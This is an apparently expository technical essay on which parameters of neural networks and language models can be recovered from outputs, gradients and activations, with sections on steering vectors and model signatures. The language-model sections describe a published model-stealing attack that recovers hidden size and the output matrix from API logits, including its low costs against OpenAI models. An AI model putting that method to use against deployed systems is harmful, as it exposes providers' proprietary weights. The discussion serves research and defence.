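One gradient reading from a network with 784 inputs and a single output replaces 785 output readings. *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli et al., 2018) uses gradient readings to learn ReLU networks with one hidden layer, and the number of queries does not depend on the number of inputs. Gradient readings also reduce rounding error. If a system reports outputs to three decimal places, two readings at inputs 0.001 apart give the slope of 6 with an error of up to 1. A gradient reading with the same number of decimals has an error of at most 0.0005. Moving the two inputs further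 apart would reduce the rounding error from output readings, but another fold might then lie between them.

Parameter gradients, the rates at which the output changes with each weight or bias, add identifiability. The networks 2·max(0, 3x − 3) and 1·max(0, 6x − 6) compute the same function, but their gradients differ because they split the scale differently between the hidden and output weights. At x = 2, the rate for the output weight is 3 in the first network and 6 in the second. The rate for the hidden unit's bias equals the output weight, which is 2 in the first and 1 in the second. Computing these gradients requires access to the network's internals, so outside users seldom have them.

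Hidden activations also fix the scale, as in the two-weight network, unless each unit's reading has an unknown gain. For example, the unit max(0, 3x − 3) has the value 3 at x = 2 and 6 at x = 3. These readings determine its weight, 3, and its bias, −3, and the network's output then determines the output weight, 2. Determining the weights and bias of a unit with d inputs takes d + 1 readings where the unit is active, at points that do not all lie on one hyperplane. If each reading is labeled with its unit, the order of the units is also fixed.

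Activations also resolve the other two ambiguities. In the always-active pair, the unit that computes 2y₁ + y₂ has the value 3 at y₁ = y₂ = 1, while its replacement has the value 6. In the network with the hidden fold, y₁ at x₁ = 4 is 3 if the unit switches on at 1, and 4 if it switches on at 0. Anyone who knows all the weights can also work out how the network responds to any intervention, but more than one account of which circuit produces a behaviour can still be valid.

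A unit that never switches on gives the same readings in every channel discussed so far, whatever its weights. If a second-layer unit has weights −1 and −2 and a bias of −1, its value is always zero, as it would be with weights −5 and −3. The network's output does not depend on the unit, and the unit's gradients are zero. To determine its weights, the experimenter would have to read its weighted sum before the network replaces negative values with zero.

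### Inputs that vary in few directions

Even for an active unit, activations determine the weights only if the inputs vary in enough directions. Suppose a unit has two inputs and no bias, and the data always have the form (t, t). The weights (1, 2) and (3, 0) then both give the reading max(0, 3t), as does any other pair that adds up to 3.

*Beyond Structural Symmetries* (Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues, 2026) analyses the general case, in which the inputs lie in a subspace, such as a plane in a high-dimensional space. A unit's output on such inputs depends on its weights only through their projection onto the subspace. If two inputs are always equal, for example, the weights (1, 2) and (3, 0) both project onto (1.5, 1.5). Bürgin and colleagues note that data and the internal values of trained networks are often close to low-dimensional, so the problem can arise in any layer. Low-dimensional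 structure can also help an observer, and researchers have used it to recover a language model's output matrix up to a transformation.

Parameter gradients do not separate these weights either. With an output weight of 1 and t > 0, the gradient for each incoming weight is t in both settings. The two gradients are always equal, so training without a penalty on large weights changes both weights by the same amount, and their difference stays at its random starting value. A penalty moves the weights towards equal values, as it does for a product of two weights, and so towards (1.5, 1.5) in both settings.

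Input gradients distinguish the two settings, since the gradient is (1, 2) in one and (3, 0) in the other. This is consistent with the rule about computable channels. Computing these gradients from outputs would require outputs at inputs off the line, such as (1, 0), where the two settings give 1 and 3. If only inputs of the form (t, t) are available, the outputs do not determine the gradients, so the gradients add information.

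The table lists which channels can distinguish four pairs of settings. In each column, the experimenter also has the outputs.

| Pair of settings | Output alone | Input gradients | Parameter gradients | Hidden activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2·max(0, 3x − 3) or 1·max(0, 6x − 6) | no | no | yes | yes |
| Hidden fold at x₁ = 1 or x₁ = 0 | no | no | yes | yes |
| Weights (1, 2) or (3, 0), inputs (t, t) only | no | yes | no | no |
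| Second-layer unit that is always off, weights (−1, −2) or (−5, −3) | no | no | no | no |

Low-dimensional inputs can also restore the reordering symmetry in networks designed to lack it. Bürgin and colleagues study networks with some weights frozen so that units are no longer interchangeable, and ask whether separate training runs then give the same role to the same unit. Suppose unit A's second weight and unit B's first weight are frozen at zero. For general inputs, the two units cannot swap roles. On inputs of the form (t, t), however, A with weights (3, 0) and B with weights (0, 3) compute the same function, so either unit can take that role.

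A penalty on large weights can still favour one of two assignments that fit the data equally well. On inputs (t, 0.01t), unit B needs a weight of 300 to match what unit A does with a weight of 3, so training with the penalty favours A.

### Finite samples and finite precision

Grillo and Montúfar list identifiability from finitely many inputs as an open question, but counting outputs gives a lower bound on how many inputs are needed. In the network with 784-dimensional inputs and 10 outputs, each input yields 10 numbers, so constraining all 89,410 visible dimensions takes at least 8,941 inputs.

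The inputs must also be in the right places. Suppose a unit computes max(0, x₁ + … + x₂₀ − 19.5) from 20 inputs between 0 and 1. It is active only in one corner of the input space, about 4 parts in 10²⁵ of the volume. Exact outputs throughout the space would reveal the unit's fold, but random sampling would in practice never find it. An experimenter who could read the unit's activation and knew which corner to examine would need only 21 well-chosen inputs to determine its weights and bias.

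Noise has a similar effect when inputs are nearly low-dimensional. Suppose the inputs have the form (t, t + δ), where t is about 1 and δ is either 0.01 or −0.01. The weights (1, 2) give an activation of 3t + 2δ, and the weights (3, 0) give 3t, so the activations differ by only 0.02. Exact readings would distinguish them immediately, but if the readings have noise with a standard deviation of 1, it takes about 22,500 readings for the difference to reach three standard errors. The same readings would determine the sum of the two weights to within about 0.007.

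## The last layer of a language model

Given a text, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Its last layer multiplies the final hidden state, a vector of h activations, by an output matrix W that has one row for each token. This produces one logit per token. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by dividing the exponential of each logit by the sum of all the exponentials.

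The vocabulary is much larger than the hidden state. Meta's open model LLaMA 7B, for example, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a hidden state of size h = 4,096. Its logit vectors have 32,000 entries but vary in only 4,096 independent directions, which lets an observer recover part of W from the logits alone.

### What the logits determine

Take a model with h = 2, three tokens, and an output matrix W with rows (2, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0). A hidden state (a, b) gives the logits (2a, b, 0). Suppose an observer sees the logits for three prompts, (2, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (1.2, 0.8, 0), but not the hidden states. The third vector is 0.6 times the first plus 0.8 times the second, and the logits for any other prompt will also be a combination of the first two. The logits have rank 2, so the observer can infer that h = 2. They all lie in the plane where the third logit is zero, which is the column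 space of W, the set of all logit vectors that W can produce.

The column space does not determine W. The matrix with rows (2, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0) has the same column space as the matrix with rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0), and the second gives the same logits as the first if the first entry of every hidden state is twice as large. More generally, for any hidden state g and any invertible h×h matrix S, the matrix WS and the hidden state S⁻¹g give the logits WS·S⁻¹g = Wg. W is therefore identifiable from the logits only up to an invertible h×h matrix, a many-dimensional version of the rescaling in the two-weight network. For LLaMA 7B, this leaves h², or 16.8 million, of W's 131 million dimensions undetermined.

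The ambiguity is real only if the earlier layers could produce the changed hidden states. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) prove that the earlier layers of a transformer, the standard architecture of language models, could do so if the model has no normalisation. Each layer reads the hidden state through one matrix and adds its result through another. Multiplying the reading matrices by S and the writing matrices by S⁻¹ changes every hidden state and leaves every output the same.

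Real logits contain rounding errors, so no vector is an exact combination of the others. Carlini and colleagues compute the singular values of the collected logits, which measure how far the vectors spread in each independent direction, and look for the largest relative drop between consecutive values. For Pythia 1.4B, the drop comes after about 2,048 values, which matches the model's hidden size, as long as there are more than 2,048 logit vectors.

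The same calculation gives a matrix with approximately the same column space as W. The researchers tested this estimate by finding the h×h matrix that best aligned it with the true W and measuring the remaining error.

| Model | Hidden size | Recovered size | Typical error per entry of W |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 768 | 757 | 0.0004 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 1,599 | 0.0006 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 2,048 | 2,047 | 0.00003 |
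| Pythia 6.9B | 4,096 | 4,096 | 0.00004 |
| LLaMA 7B | 4,096 | 4,096 | 0.00008 |
| LLaMA 65B | 8,192 | 8,192 | 0.00005 |
| OpenAI ada | 1,024 | 1,024 | 0.0005 |
| OpenAI babbage | 2,048 | 2,048 | 0.0007 |
| OpenAI babbage-002 | 1,536 | 1,536 | not attempted |

Randomly initialised weights differ from the true ones by about 0.02 per entry. The alignment uses the true W, which an outsider would not have, so the errors measure only how well the method recovers the column space.

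OpenAI had not published the sizes of the three models, but it permitted the test and confirmed the results. Recovering each size cost $1 or $2, and recovering the matrices cost $4 for ada and $12 for babbage. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to make such recovery harder.

The data identify GPT-2 Small's hidden dimension in principle but not in practice. At the model's default precision its hidden states span only 757 directions. At higher precision they span all 768, but the smallest dozen or so singular values are far below the others.

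### What normalisation adds

Nearly all language models normalise the hidden state before the last layer, which gives it a fixed length. A learned weight then rescales each entry, and W includes these weights from here on. If the fixed length is 1, all normalised hidden states lie on the unit sphere, which is a circle when h = 2. Multiplying by W turns the sphere into an ellipsoid (an ellipse when h = 2).

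In the example, the hidden states have the form (cos θ, sin θ) and the logits are (2 cos θ, sin θ, 0). The first two logits, z₁ and z₂, satisfy (z₁/2)² + z₂² = 1, so they lie on an ellipse with half-axes 2 and 1. Normalisation rules out the alternative matrix with rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0), because that matrix would need hidden states (2 cos θ, sin θ), whose length varies between 1 and 2.

Normalisation does not rule out a rotation, because rotating a circle leaves it unchanged. If another network had the same hidden states turned by 45 degrees, and an output matrix with rows (1.41, 1.41), (−0.71, 0.71) and (0, 0), it would give the same logits on every prompt. The remaining ambiguity, a rotation possibly combined with a reflection, has h(h−1)/2 dimensions instead of h², or one instead of four in the example. Khilar (2026), in *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, points out that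 no statistic of the logits can reduce it further, because the logits agree on every prompt.

Carlini and colleagues prove that the earlier layers can compensate for a rotation even with normalisation, because rotating a vector does not change its length. RMSNorm only rescales the vector, but LayerNorm first subtracts the average of the vector's entries, so with LayerNorm the rotation must also preserve that step.

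Logits can reveal whether a model uses LayerNorm or RMSNorm. LayerNorm removes one direction from the hidden states, but a learned constant added afterwards usually hides this. Subtracting the average logit vector from each logit vector cancels the constant. The rank of the logit matrix then falls by one for LayerNorm and stays the same for RMSNorm. Carlini and colleagues found this drop in ada and babbage.

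The length of each row of W and the angles between rows are identifiable, because a rotation preserves them. In both versions of the example, the rows have lengths 2, 1 and 0, and the first two are perpendicular. The angle between the hidden states of two prompts is also identifiable. Individual activations are not, so we cannot tell from the logits whether a given unit of the hidden state responds to a particular kind of text.

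Knowing something about the weights could narrow the ambiguity. If the observer knew that every entry of W was a whole number, only eight matrices would fit the logits in the example, and they would differ only in the order and signs of their columns. Carlini and colleagues suggest using the fact that companies often store weights in 4 or 8 bits, which limits each entry to a small set of values. They also note that finding the matrix whose entries all belong to such a set is computationally hard in general.

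### What probabilities hide

Adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the softmax probabilities, because it multiplies every exponential by the same factor, which cancels in the division. Adding the same row vector r to every row of W adds r·g to every logit, so it doesn't change the probabilities, even though r·g varies from prompt to prompt.

With r = (1, 1), the rows in the example become (3, 1), (1, 2) and (1, 1). The hidden state (1, 0) now gives the logits (3, 1, 1) instead of (2, 0, 0). Both give the probabilities 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11.

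Adding r changes the rows' lengths and the angles between them. For example, the first two rows were perpendicular, and after adding r the angle between them is 45 degrees. The differences between rows stay the same, and an observer can identify them from probabilities up to a rotation. An observer who sees only probabilities therefore cannot tell whether the model represents two tokens by similar vectors.

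Subtracting the average log-probability from each log-probability gives the same result as subtracting the average logit from each logit. An observer who sees the log-probabilities can therefore compute the centred logits. Since centring is linear, these also lie on an ellipse, and in the example its half-axes are about 1.69 and 0.68 instead of 2 and 1. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (2026) uses the centred matrix to sort the directions of the hidden state by how strongly they move the logits. The half-axes are the factors by which the centred matrix stretches these directions.

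If no direction of the hidden state changes all logits by the same amount, the ellipse of centred logits still determines the hidden states up to a rotation, so centring loses no information about the angles between them. A separate question, which matters for steering vectors, is whether two separately trained models that output the same probabilities must have linearly related hidden states.

### Fitting the ellipse

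An ellipse centred on zero has the equation Az₁² + Bz₁z₂ + Cz₂² = 1, so three logit vectors can determine it. In the example, the vector (2, 0, 0) gives A = 1/4, (0, 1, 0) gives C = 1, and (1.2, 0.8, 0) then gives B = 0. With h dimensions and an unknown centre, the equation has h(h+3)/2 unknowns. For h = 512, the observer needs 131,840 logit vectors to determine the ellipse but only about 512 to determine the column space.

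*Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) fits the ellipse of a language model with a million parameters and h = 64. The fit closely recovered the centre and the lengths and directions of the half-axes, though the lengths were slightly too short. Normalisation adds a small constant before dividing, to avoid dividing by zero, so real hidden states fall just short of the sphere and the logits lie just inside the ellipse. The effect is weaker in larger models.

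The method is impractical for large models. Finlayson and colleagues estimate that, at September 2025 prices, collecting enough outputs would cost about $1,000 for babbage-002, $150,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo, and over $16 million for a model with h = 8,192 at the price of gpt-4-turbo. The computing time for the fit grows with the sixth power of h, so doubling h multiplies it by 64. Extrapolating from fits with up to 256 dimensions, they roughly estimate that the fit would take thousands of years for a typical model with 70 billion parameters, though a faster algorithm may exist.

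Checking an output against a known ellipse takes little computation, and Finlayson and colleagues propose using the ellipse as a signature of the model. They collected outputs from Olmo 2, Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 and gpt-oss, moved each one into the column spaces of the other models, and measured its distance from every ellipse. The ellipse of the model that produced the output was always the closest, by several orders of magnitude. The test also distinguished the final version of Olmo 2 from the last version saved before it.

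Khilar tested the recovery on a simulated last layer with hidden size h = 64. Without noise, the ellipse determined W up to a rotation, with errors of about 6 parts in 10¹⁶. The error in W rose in proportion to the noise, reaching 0.036 with logits of about unit size and noise of standard deviation 1. The singular values still gave the correct hidden size at that noise level.

### The order of the tokens

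An observer might see only the order of the tokens by probability. In the three-token example all six orders can occur, as they can for any W whose three rows do not lie on one line. A list of the possible orders would therefore reveal almost nothing about W.

With more tokens, most orders become impossible, and which ones remain depends on W. *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues, 2026) found that a random matrix with seven tokens and h = 3 allows 352 of the 5,040 orders. The researchers also gave Pythia 70M one more training step, which changed no weight by more than about 0.0001. Afterwards, the model could not produce any of the 100 full rankings they had collected from it before.

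The possible orders thus constrain W very tightly, but W is still hard to compute from them. The researchers prove that finding a matrix that can produce a given set of rankings is NP-hard, which means that no efficient general method is known and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. The column space of W can be estimated with less computation from how often tokens rank high together. If the hidden states are normally distributed and all logits have the same variance, these correlations determine the column space. Real hidden states are only roughly normal. The estimate for Pythia 70M came fairly close to the true column space but was too coarse to reproduce the model's possible rankings.

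### Hidden states as a second channel

Recording the hidden states along with the logits removes the rotation. In the example, the hidden state (1, 0) gives the logits (2, 0, 0), the first column of W. The hidden state (0.6, 0.8) gives (1.2, 0.8, 0). Subtracting 0.6 times the first column from these logits and dividing by 0.8 gives (0, 1, 0), the second column. In general, h linearly independent hidden states and their logits determine W completely. Carlini and colleagues note that earlier researchers recovered a private last layer in a similar way when the rest of the model was public, since anyone could then compute the hidden states.

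Hidden states and probabilities together determine W only up to a vector r added to every row, because adding r changes neither. The table gives the number of undetermined dimensions of W for RMSNorm.

| What the observer has | Undetermined dimensions | Example, h = 2 | LLaMA 7B, h = 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logits, no normalisation | h² | 4 | 16,777,216 |
| Logits, normalised hidden states | h(h−1)/2 | 1 | 8,386,560 |
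| Probabilities, normalised hidden states | h(h+1)/2 | 3 | 8,390,656 |
| Probabilities and recorded hidden states | h | 2 | 4,096 |
| Logits and recorded hidden states | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An unknown gain is less of a problem here than in the two-weight network. Suppose a device multiplies the two entries of the normalised hidden state by unknown gains of 3 and 5. The true values lie on a circle of radius 1, so the readings lie on an ellipse with half-axes 3 and 5. We can therefore recover both gains from the readings, except for their signs.

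### Why earlier layers stay out of reach

Recovering W depends on the last layer being linear and having more outputs than inputs. The earlier layers are nonlinear, and Carlini and colleagues see no obvious way to extend the method to them. Khilar argues that a better algorithm would not be enough, because many different settings of the earlier layers give exactly the same outputs.

Khilar's example is a small, artificial model with h = 64 in which a layer of 32 units adds its result to the hidden state. The inputs to this layer vary in only 8 of the 64 directions. As in a ReLU network with low-dimensional inputs, the weights' components in the other 56 directions cannot be observed, which leaves 32 × 56 = 1,792 of the layer's 2,048 incoming weights undetermined. Even the number of units is not identifiable, since adding two units that cancel each other changes no output. Khilar leaves open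 how much of a real model is unidentifiable in this way.

The logits give some information about the layer below. In Khilar's model the hidden states span 40 dimensions, so the singular values suggest a hidden size of 40. Within a small neighbourhood, however, the hidden states vary in only 7 or 8 directions, close to the true size of 8. They lie on a curved surface, much as a circle is a one-dimensional curve that spans two dimensions. The difference between the two counts shows that a nonlinear layer has mapped a low-dimensional input onto this surface.

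Other earlier layers are identifiable in theory but have almost no measurable effect. *Identifiability and Observability of Deep Normalized Attention* (Konda, 2026) studies networks made only of attention layers. Each layer replaces every token's vector with a weighted average of all the vectors, using weights set by a matrix of scores. Konda proves that the network's outputs determine every score matrix except in special cases. But averaging makes the vectors more alike, so the scores of later layers have less and less effect.

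If t is a common scale for the weights behind the scores, then for small t the output's sensitivity to the first four layers shrinks like t, t⁵, t¹⁷ and t⁵³ respectively. Halving t therefore weakens the signal from the fourth layer by a factor of about 9 million billion. In a three-layer network, only 40 of the 52 visible dimensions showed up in ordinary double precision, but all 52 did with 120 digits. Konda also simulated the recovery of a single unknown weight in the second layer, with everything else known. The error was 0.5 per cent with output noise of about 10⁻¹⁰ and 131 per cent with noise a thousand times larger.

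These figures do not apply directly to language models. Konda's networks lack skip connections, which add each layer's input to its output and can keep the vectors from becoming alike. They also have only one attention head per layer, whereas language models use several, each with its own scores.

Using several heads again creates exact ambiguities. For example, two heads with identical scores are as ambiguous as two identical ReLU units. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (2026) shows that input and output values do not, in general, uniquely determine the parameters of a multi-head layer. They do determine them, up to the order of the heads, if the heads operate in mutually perpendicular subspaces. *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries* (2026) gives a recovery method for one-layer models under extra conditions. Both papers assume that the experimenter can feed in any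 vectors and read the output values, whereas a language model accepts only tokens from its vocabulary.

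## Steering vectors and internal representations

A steering vector is a direction that an experimenter adds to a language model's activations to change its behaviour. To make a model write more formally, she might record one layer's activations on prompts that call for formal writing and on prompts that call for casual writing, then subtract the casual average from the formal one. While the model writes, she adds this difference, multiplied by a strength α, to the same layer's activations. Researchers often treat a vector that works as the model's internal representation of formality, which is justified only if no other vector would have worked equally well.

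### What the output reveals about a steering vector

Let J be the Jacobian of the logits with respect to the hidden state at the steered layer. Adding a steering vector v with strength α to that hidden state changes the logits by about αJv. If n is in the null space of J, meaning Jn = 0, then v and v + n change the logits equally to first order. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) concludes from this that a steering vector cannot be identified from behaviour. The vector's length is also ambiguous, since doubling v and halving α has no effect, but fixing the length by convention removes this ambiguity.

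J differs from prompt to prompt. As with any joint fit, a direction is undetectable only if it lies in the null space of J for every prompt, so adding prompts helps only if it shrinks this shared null space. Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that it does not, because every prompt probes the same few dimensions, but they assume this overlap without measuring J.

Suppose the hidden state has three entries (a, b, c), and the later layers compute the output a + max(0, b − 3) from it. Prompt A gives the hidden state (1, 2, 0) and the output 1. Prompt B gives (1, 4, 0) and the output 2.

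| Steering vector | Prompt A, strength 0.5 | Prompt A, strength 3 | Prompt B, strength 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 1.5 | 4 | 2.5 |
| (1, 1, 0) | 1.5 | 6 | 3 |
| (1, 0, 1) | 1.5 | 4 | 2.5 |

With prompt A and a low strength, all three vectors have the same effect. At a strength of 3, (1, 1, 0) pushes b past its threshold, so the linear approximation fails and this vector has a different effect from the other two. With prompt B, b is already past the threshold, so the effect of (1, 1, 0) differs even at low strength. No prompt or strength distinguishes (1, 0, 1) from (1, 0, 0), because c doesn't affect the later layers. The unidentifiable part of a steering vector therefore depends on how many directions in a real model are like c rather than b.

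### Experiments on Llama and Qwen

Venkatesh and Kurapath steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at layer 16 of 32 and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct at layer 18 of 36. They studied formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness, and computed each steering vector from 50 pairs of contrasting prompts. They then added random vectors perpendicular to the steering vector and used classifiers to score the trait in the outputs for 100 new prompts.

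The scores hardly changed. The researchers measured the change with Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, and counted anything below 0.2 as negligible. Over ten random vectors per trait, d averaged about 0.12 for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen. The scores also stayed close at every strength they tried, up to 3. When they extracted the vector a second way, from the direction in which the activations varied most, the resulting vectors were at quite different angles, and d stayed below 0.27. However, this test compared the two steered outputs with each other, and these would also agree if neither vector had much effect.

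These results show that many vectors produce similar trait scores, but not that the differences between those vectors lie in the null space of J. If a trait depends on one direction in Llama's 4,096-dimensional activation space, a random vector typically has only about 1/64 of its length along that direction, so it would barely move the trait score even if J had no null space.

The logits provide a more direct test. Venkatesh and Kurapath added a perpendicular vector as long as the steering vector, and it moved the logits 0.54 to 1.05 times as far as the steering vector had. A vector in the null space would have barely moved them. They instead stress that this shift was smaller than the one from replacing the steering vector with a random one, with ratios from 0.47 to 0.73. But replacing a vector removes one effect and adds another. If the two effects are equally large and unrelated, the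 expected ratio is 1/√2, or about 0.71, and the five ratios for Qwen lie between 0.67 and 0.73.

Venkatesh and Kurapath's estimate of the size of the null space has a similar problem. They recorded activations on 200 prompts, found that these varied noticeably in only about 60 directions for Llama and 116 to 139 for Qwen, and assumed that the other directions had no effect on the output. But the later layers may respond to directions in which the recorded activations don't vary, and such directions are not in the null space of J. For example, a ReLU unit whose inputs always have the form (t, t) can still respond strongly to an input off that line. The sample size also limits the count, since 200 activation vectors cannot vary in more than 199 directions, whatever the model. They acknowledge that they did not check whether the directions without variation match the null space.

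The result was also less stable across prompts than the main test suggests. When the researchers compared familiar prompts with new topics and genres, d reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness on the familiar prompts. They attribute this to noisy classifiers, but noise increases the standard deviation of the scores, which makes d smaller. The null-space argument is valid wherever a null space exists, but the experiments do not establish its size in these two models.

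### Neurons that act through normalisation

A language model's output matrix maps some directions in the last layer to almost nothing. Some neurons in the final layers write almost entirely to these directions, and *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) explains how they still affect the output.

A neuron can make a model less confident without favouring any token. Suppose the final hidden state is (3, 4, 0). Normalisation divides it by its length, 5, and the output matrix multiplies the first two entries by 10 to give the logits of two tokens. A third token always has the logit 0. The logits are then 6, 8 and 0, and the most likely token has a probability of 0.88. If a neuron adds 12 to the third entry, which the matrix doesn't use, the length becomes 13 and the logits become 2.3, 3.1 and 0. The same token is still the most likely, but its probability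 falls to 0.66.

Direct logit attribution, a common interpretation method, multiplies a neuron's output weights by the output matrix to find which tokens the neuron promotes. For the neuron in the example, the product is zero, so the method misses the neuron's effect. First-order sensitivities miss this effect too. At (3, 4, 0), a small change in the unread entry leaves the length unchanged to first order, so J assigns that entry no effect, although changing it by 12 has a large effect.

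Earlier researchers had discovered these neurons and named them entropy neurons. Stolfo and colleagues identified them in GPT-2 Small by their output weights, which are unusually large but shift all logits by nearly the same amount. To test how the neurons work, they replaced a neuron's activation with its average over a set of texts and measured how much the model's loss changed on 25,600 tokens. They did this once with the normalisation scale free to change and once with it held fixed. For 100 randomly chosen neurons in GPT-2 Small, the two versions gave about the same result. For six entropy neurons, holding the scale fixed removed much of the effect, and in some cases nearly all of it.

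In GPT-2 Small, entropy neurons write to roughly the 12 directions, out of 768, that the output matrix is least sensitive to. Such neurons also appear in Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA 2 7B. A steering vector with a component along these directions could therefore change how confident the model is without changing its top choice.

### What activations, later layers and interventions add

An experimenter who reads the steered layer can distinguish steering vectors that have the same effect on the output. The average difference in activations between two sets of prompts is identifiable. In the three-entry example, suppose this difference is (1, 0, 2). The activations show that c changes between the formal and casual prompts, and the outputs show that only a affects the answer.

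Neither channel shows that c represents formality. In one of Venkatesh and Kurapath's formality pairs, one prompt asks for a professional email summarising quarterly performance and the other asks for a text to a friend about the quarter. The prompts differ in medium, audience and formality, so the vector mixes all three. More pairs of this kind would only make the estimate of that mixture more precise. Pairs that change the formality but keep the medium and audience the same would separate formality from the other two.

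Activations at a later layer can reveal effects that never reach the output. If layer 18 responds to a component added at layer 16 and layer 25 cancels the response, the activations at layer 20 change even though the logits don't. However, skip connections carry the added vector forward, so the activations at layer 20 would change after almost any addition, including one that the model never uses.

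Interventions can show whether the model uses a component. If the experimenter overwrites c with its average value and the output stays the same on every prompt she cares about, the model does not need the variation in c for those outputs. If she has the weights, she can also compute J for each prompt and remove the part of the steering vector that lies in the null space shared across prompts. This leaves the unique shortest vector with the same first-order effect. Choosing the shortest vector is a convention, like the penalty that selects equal weights in the two-weight network, and does not show that the model represents formality that way. Tracing the path from the steered layer to the output leads to a similar uniqueness problem for circuits.

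### Models with the same next-token probabilities

A steering vector belongs to one model, but researchers also want to know whether separately trained models have similar internal representations. A theorem shows that if two models assign the same probabilities to every next token after every text, their final hidden states match up to an invertible linear map, provided that both models have the same hidden size h and meet a diversity condition. The condition requires that the hidden states span all h dimensions and that the differences between rows of the output matrix do too. Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024) generalise this theorem in *All or None* and credit it to earlier work, including a 2021 paper by Roeder and colleagues.

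The logarithm of the ratio between two tokens' probabilities equals the dot product of the hidden state and the difference between the tokens' rows in the unembedding matrix. For example, a model with hidden states (a, b) and rows (2, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0) has log-ratios 2a and b against the last token. Another model with hidden states (a′, b′) and rows (1, 1), (0, 1) and (0, 0) has log-ratios a′ + b′ and b′. If the two models' probabilities agree on every text, then a′ = 2a − b and b′ = b, which is an invertible linear map. This holds however each network computes its hidden states.

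The map keeps linear probes linear but can change angles. A probe that classifies texts as English when 2a + b > 1 becomes the probe a′ + 2b′ > 1 in the other model. The hidden states (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular, but their counterparts (2, 0) and (−1, 1) form an angle of 135 degrees. The map preserves angles only under further conditions, such as normalised hidden states in both models.

Marconato and colleagues drop the diversity condition and the requirement of equal hidden sizes. The linear map then relates only the components of the hidden states and rows that affect the probabilities, and the others can be anything. Researchers have often observed that the difference between the rows for "easy" and "easiest" is parallel to the difference for "lucky" and "luckiest". Suppose these differences are (1, 0, 0) and (2, 0, 0) in a model whose hidden states always have 0 as their last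 entry. Another model with the same probabilities could have the differences (1, 0, 5) and (2, 0, −1), which are not parallel.

The part of the parallelism that survives is determined by the probabilities. Two row differences are parallel within the components that affect the probabilities exactly when the log-ratio for one pair of tokens is a fixed multiple of the log-ratio for the other pair after every text. Marconato and colleagues prove a similar result for properties that involve a question appended to a text, such as "Is the text written in English?" In some models, a linear formula applied to the hidden state for the text alone gives the relative probabilities of "yes" and "no" after the question. If that formula uses only components that affect the probabilities, then every model with the same distribution has this property. The result does not explain why any model has the property,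 but Marconato and colleagues suggest that the regularities of human text are responsible.

The theorem applies only to the final hidden state, because it treats the computation before that state as an arbitrary function. It gives no information about an earlier layer, such as layer 16, where a steering vector might act. It also requires the models to assign exactly equal probabilities, which separately trained models never do.

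### Models with nearly the same probabilities

If two models' probabilities are only nearly equal, their representations can be very different. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) proves this when closeness is measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average log-ratio between two models' probabilities, weighted by the first model's. Training reduces this divergence to bring a model closer to the data.

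Their proof rearranges clusters of hidden states, as in this example with h = 2. There are four tokens, A, B, C and D, and four kinds of prompt, each with one correct token. The hidden state is a unit vector. In one model it points north for A, east for B, south for C and west for D, and each token's row points the same way with length ρ. The other model swaps the directions for B and C. No linear map connects the two sets of hidden states, because A and C are opposite in one model and perpendicular in the other, and linear maps keep opposite vectors opposite.

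With ρ = 1, each model gives the correct token a probability of 0.53, and the KL divergence is 0.12. With ρ = 10, the probability is 0.9999 and the divergence is 0.00045. Raising ρ further brings the divergence as close to zero as we like, but the hidden states stay as different as before.

The difference still appears in the probabilities of the unlikely tokens. On a prompt for A with ρ = 10, one model makes B about 22,000 times as likely as C, and the other does the reverse. An observer with exact log-probabilities would see this immediately, but one who only samples tokens would see B from the first model about once in 22,000 draws. The KL divergence gives so little weight to such rare events that training hardly corrects them.

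Nielsen and colleagues also define a distance between models based on how log-probability ratios vary across inputs and tokens. It gives unlikely tokens as much weight as likely ones. They prove that when this distance between two models is small, the models' representations are close to linear transformations of each other.

Some image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, performed about equally well but had substantially different representations, apparently because the clusters in those representations were arranged differently. On synthetic data, wider networks learned distributions that were closer to each other, and their representations were more similar. The effect may be weaker in language models, because many texts have several common continuations, and the data constrain the relative probabilities of common continuations much better than those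 of tokens that almost never occur.

### Mode blindness in masked prediction

A model with a low training loss can also be wrong about the data as a whole. In masked prediction, which is used to train BERT and several diffusion language models, a model learns to fill in hidden parts of a text or image from the visible parts. In *An Identifiability Theory of Masked Prediction*, Cai and Shi (2026) studied data that fall into separate groups, or modes, such as code and prose. They showed that a model can predict the masked parts almost perfectly and still be wrong about how common each mode is, a failure they call mode blindness.

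Suppose half of all documents are code, but a model has learned that 80 per cent are. With every word masked, the KL divergence between the correct probabilities and the model's is 0.22. Now suppose the visible words show with 99 per cent certainty whether the document is code. If the correct probability of code is 99 per cent, the model gives 99.7 per cent, and if it is 1 per cent, the model gives 3.9 per cent. The average divergence is about 0.011, one twentieth of its value with no context. Each further word that helps to show whether the document is code reduces it again.

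Cai and Shi prove that if large contexts reliably reveal the mode, the extra loss from a wrong mode proportion falls exponentially with the number of visible positions. With two modes, this extra loss depends on how uncertain the mode remains after the model sees the context, averaged over all the masks used in training. Mixing mask patterns therefore doesn't help if every pattern leaves much of the text visible, because each adds almost no extra loss. Adding some masks that leave very little text visible makes the loss sensitive to the proportion again.

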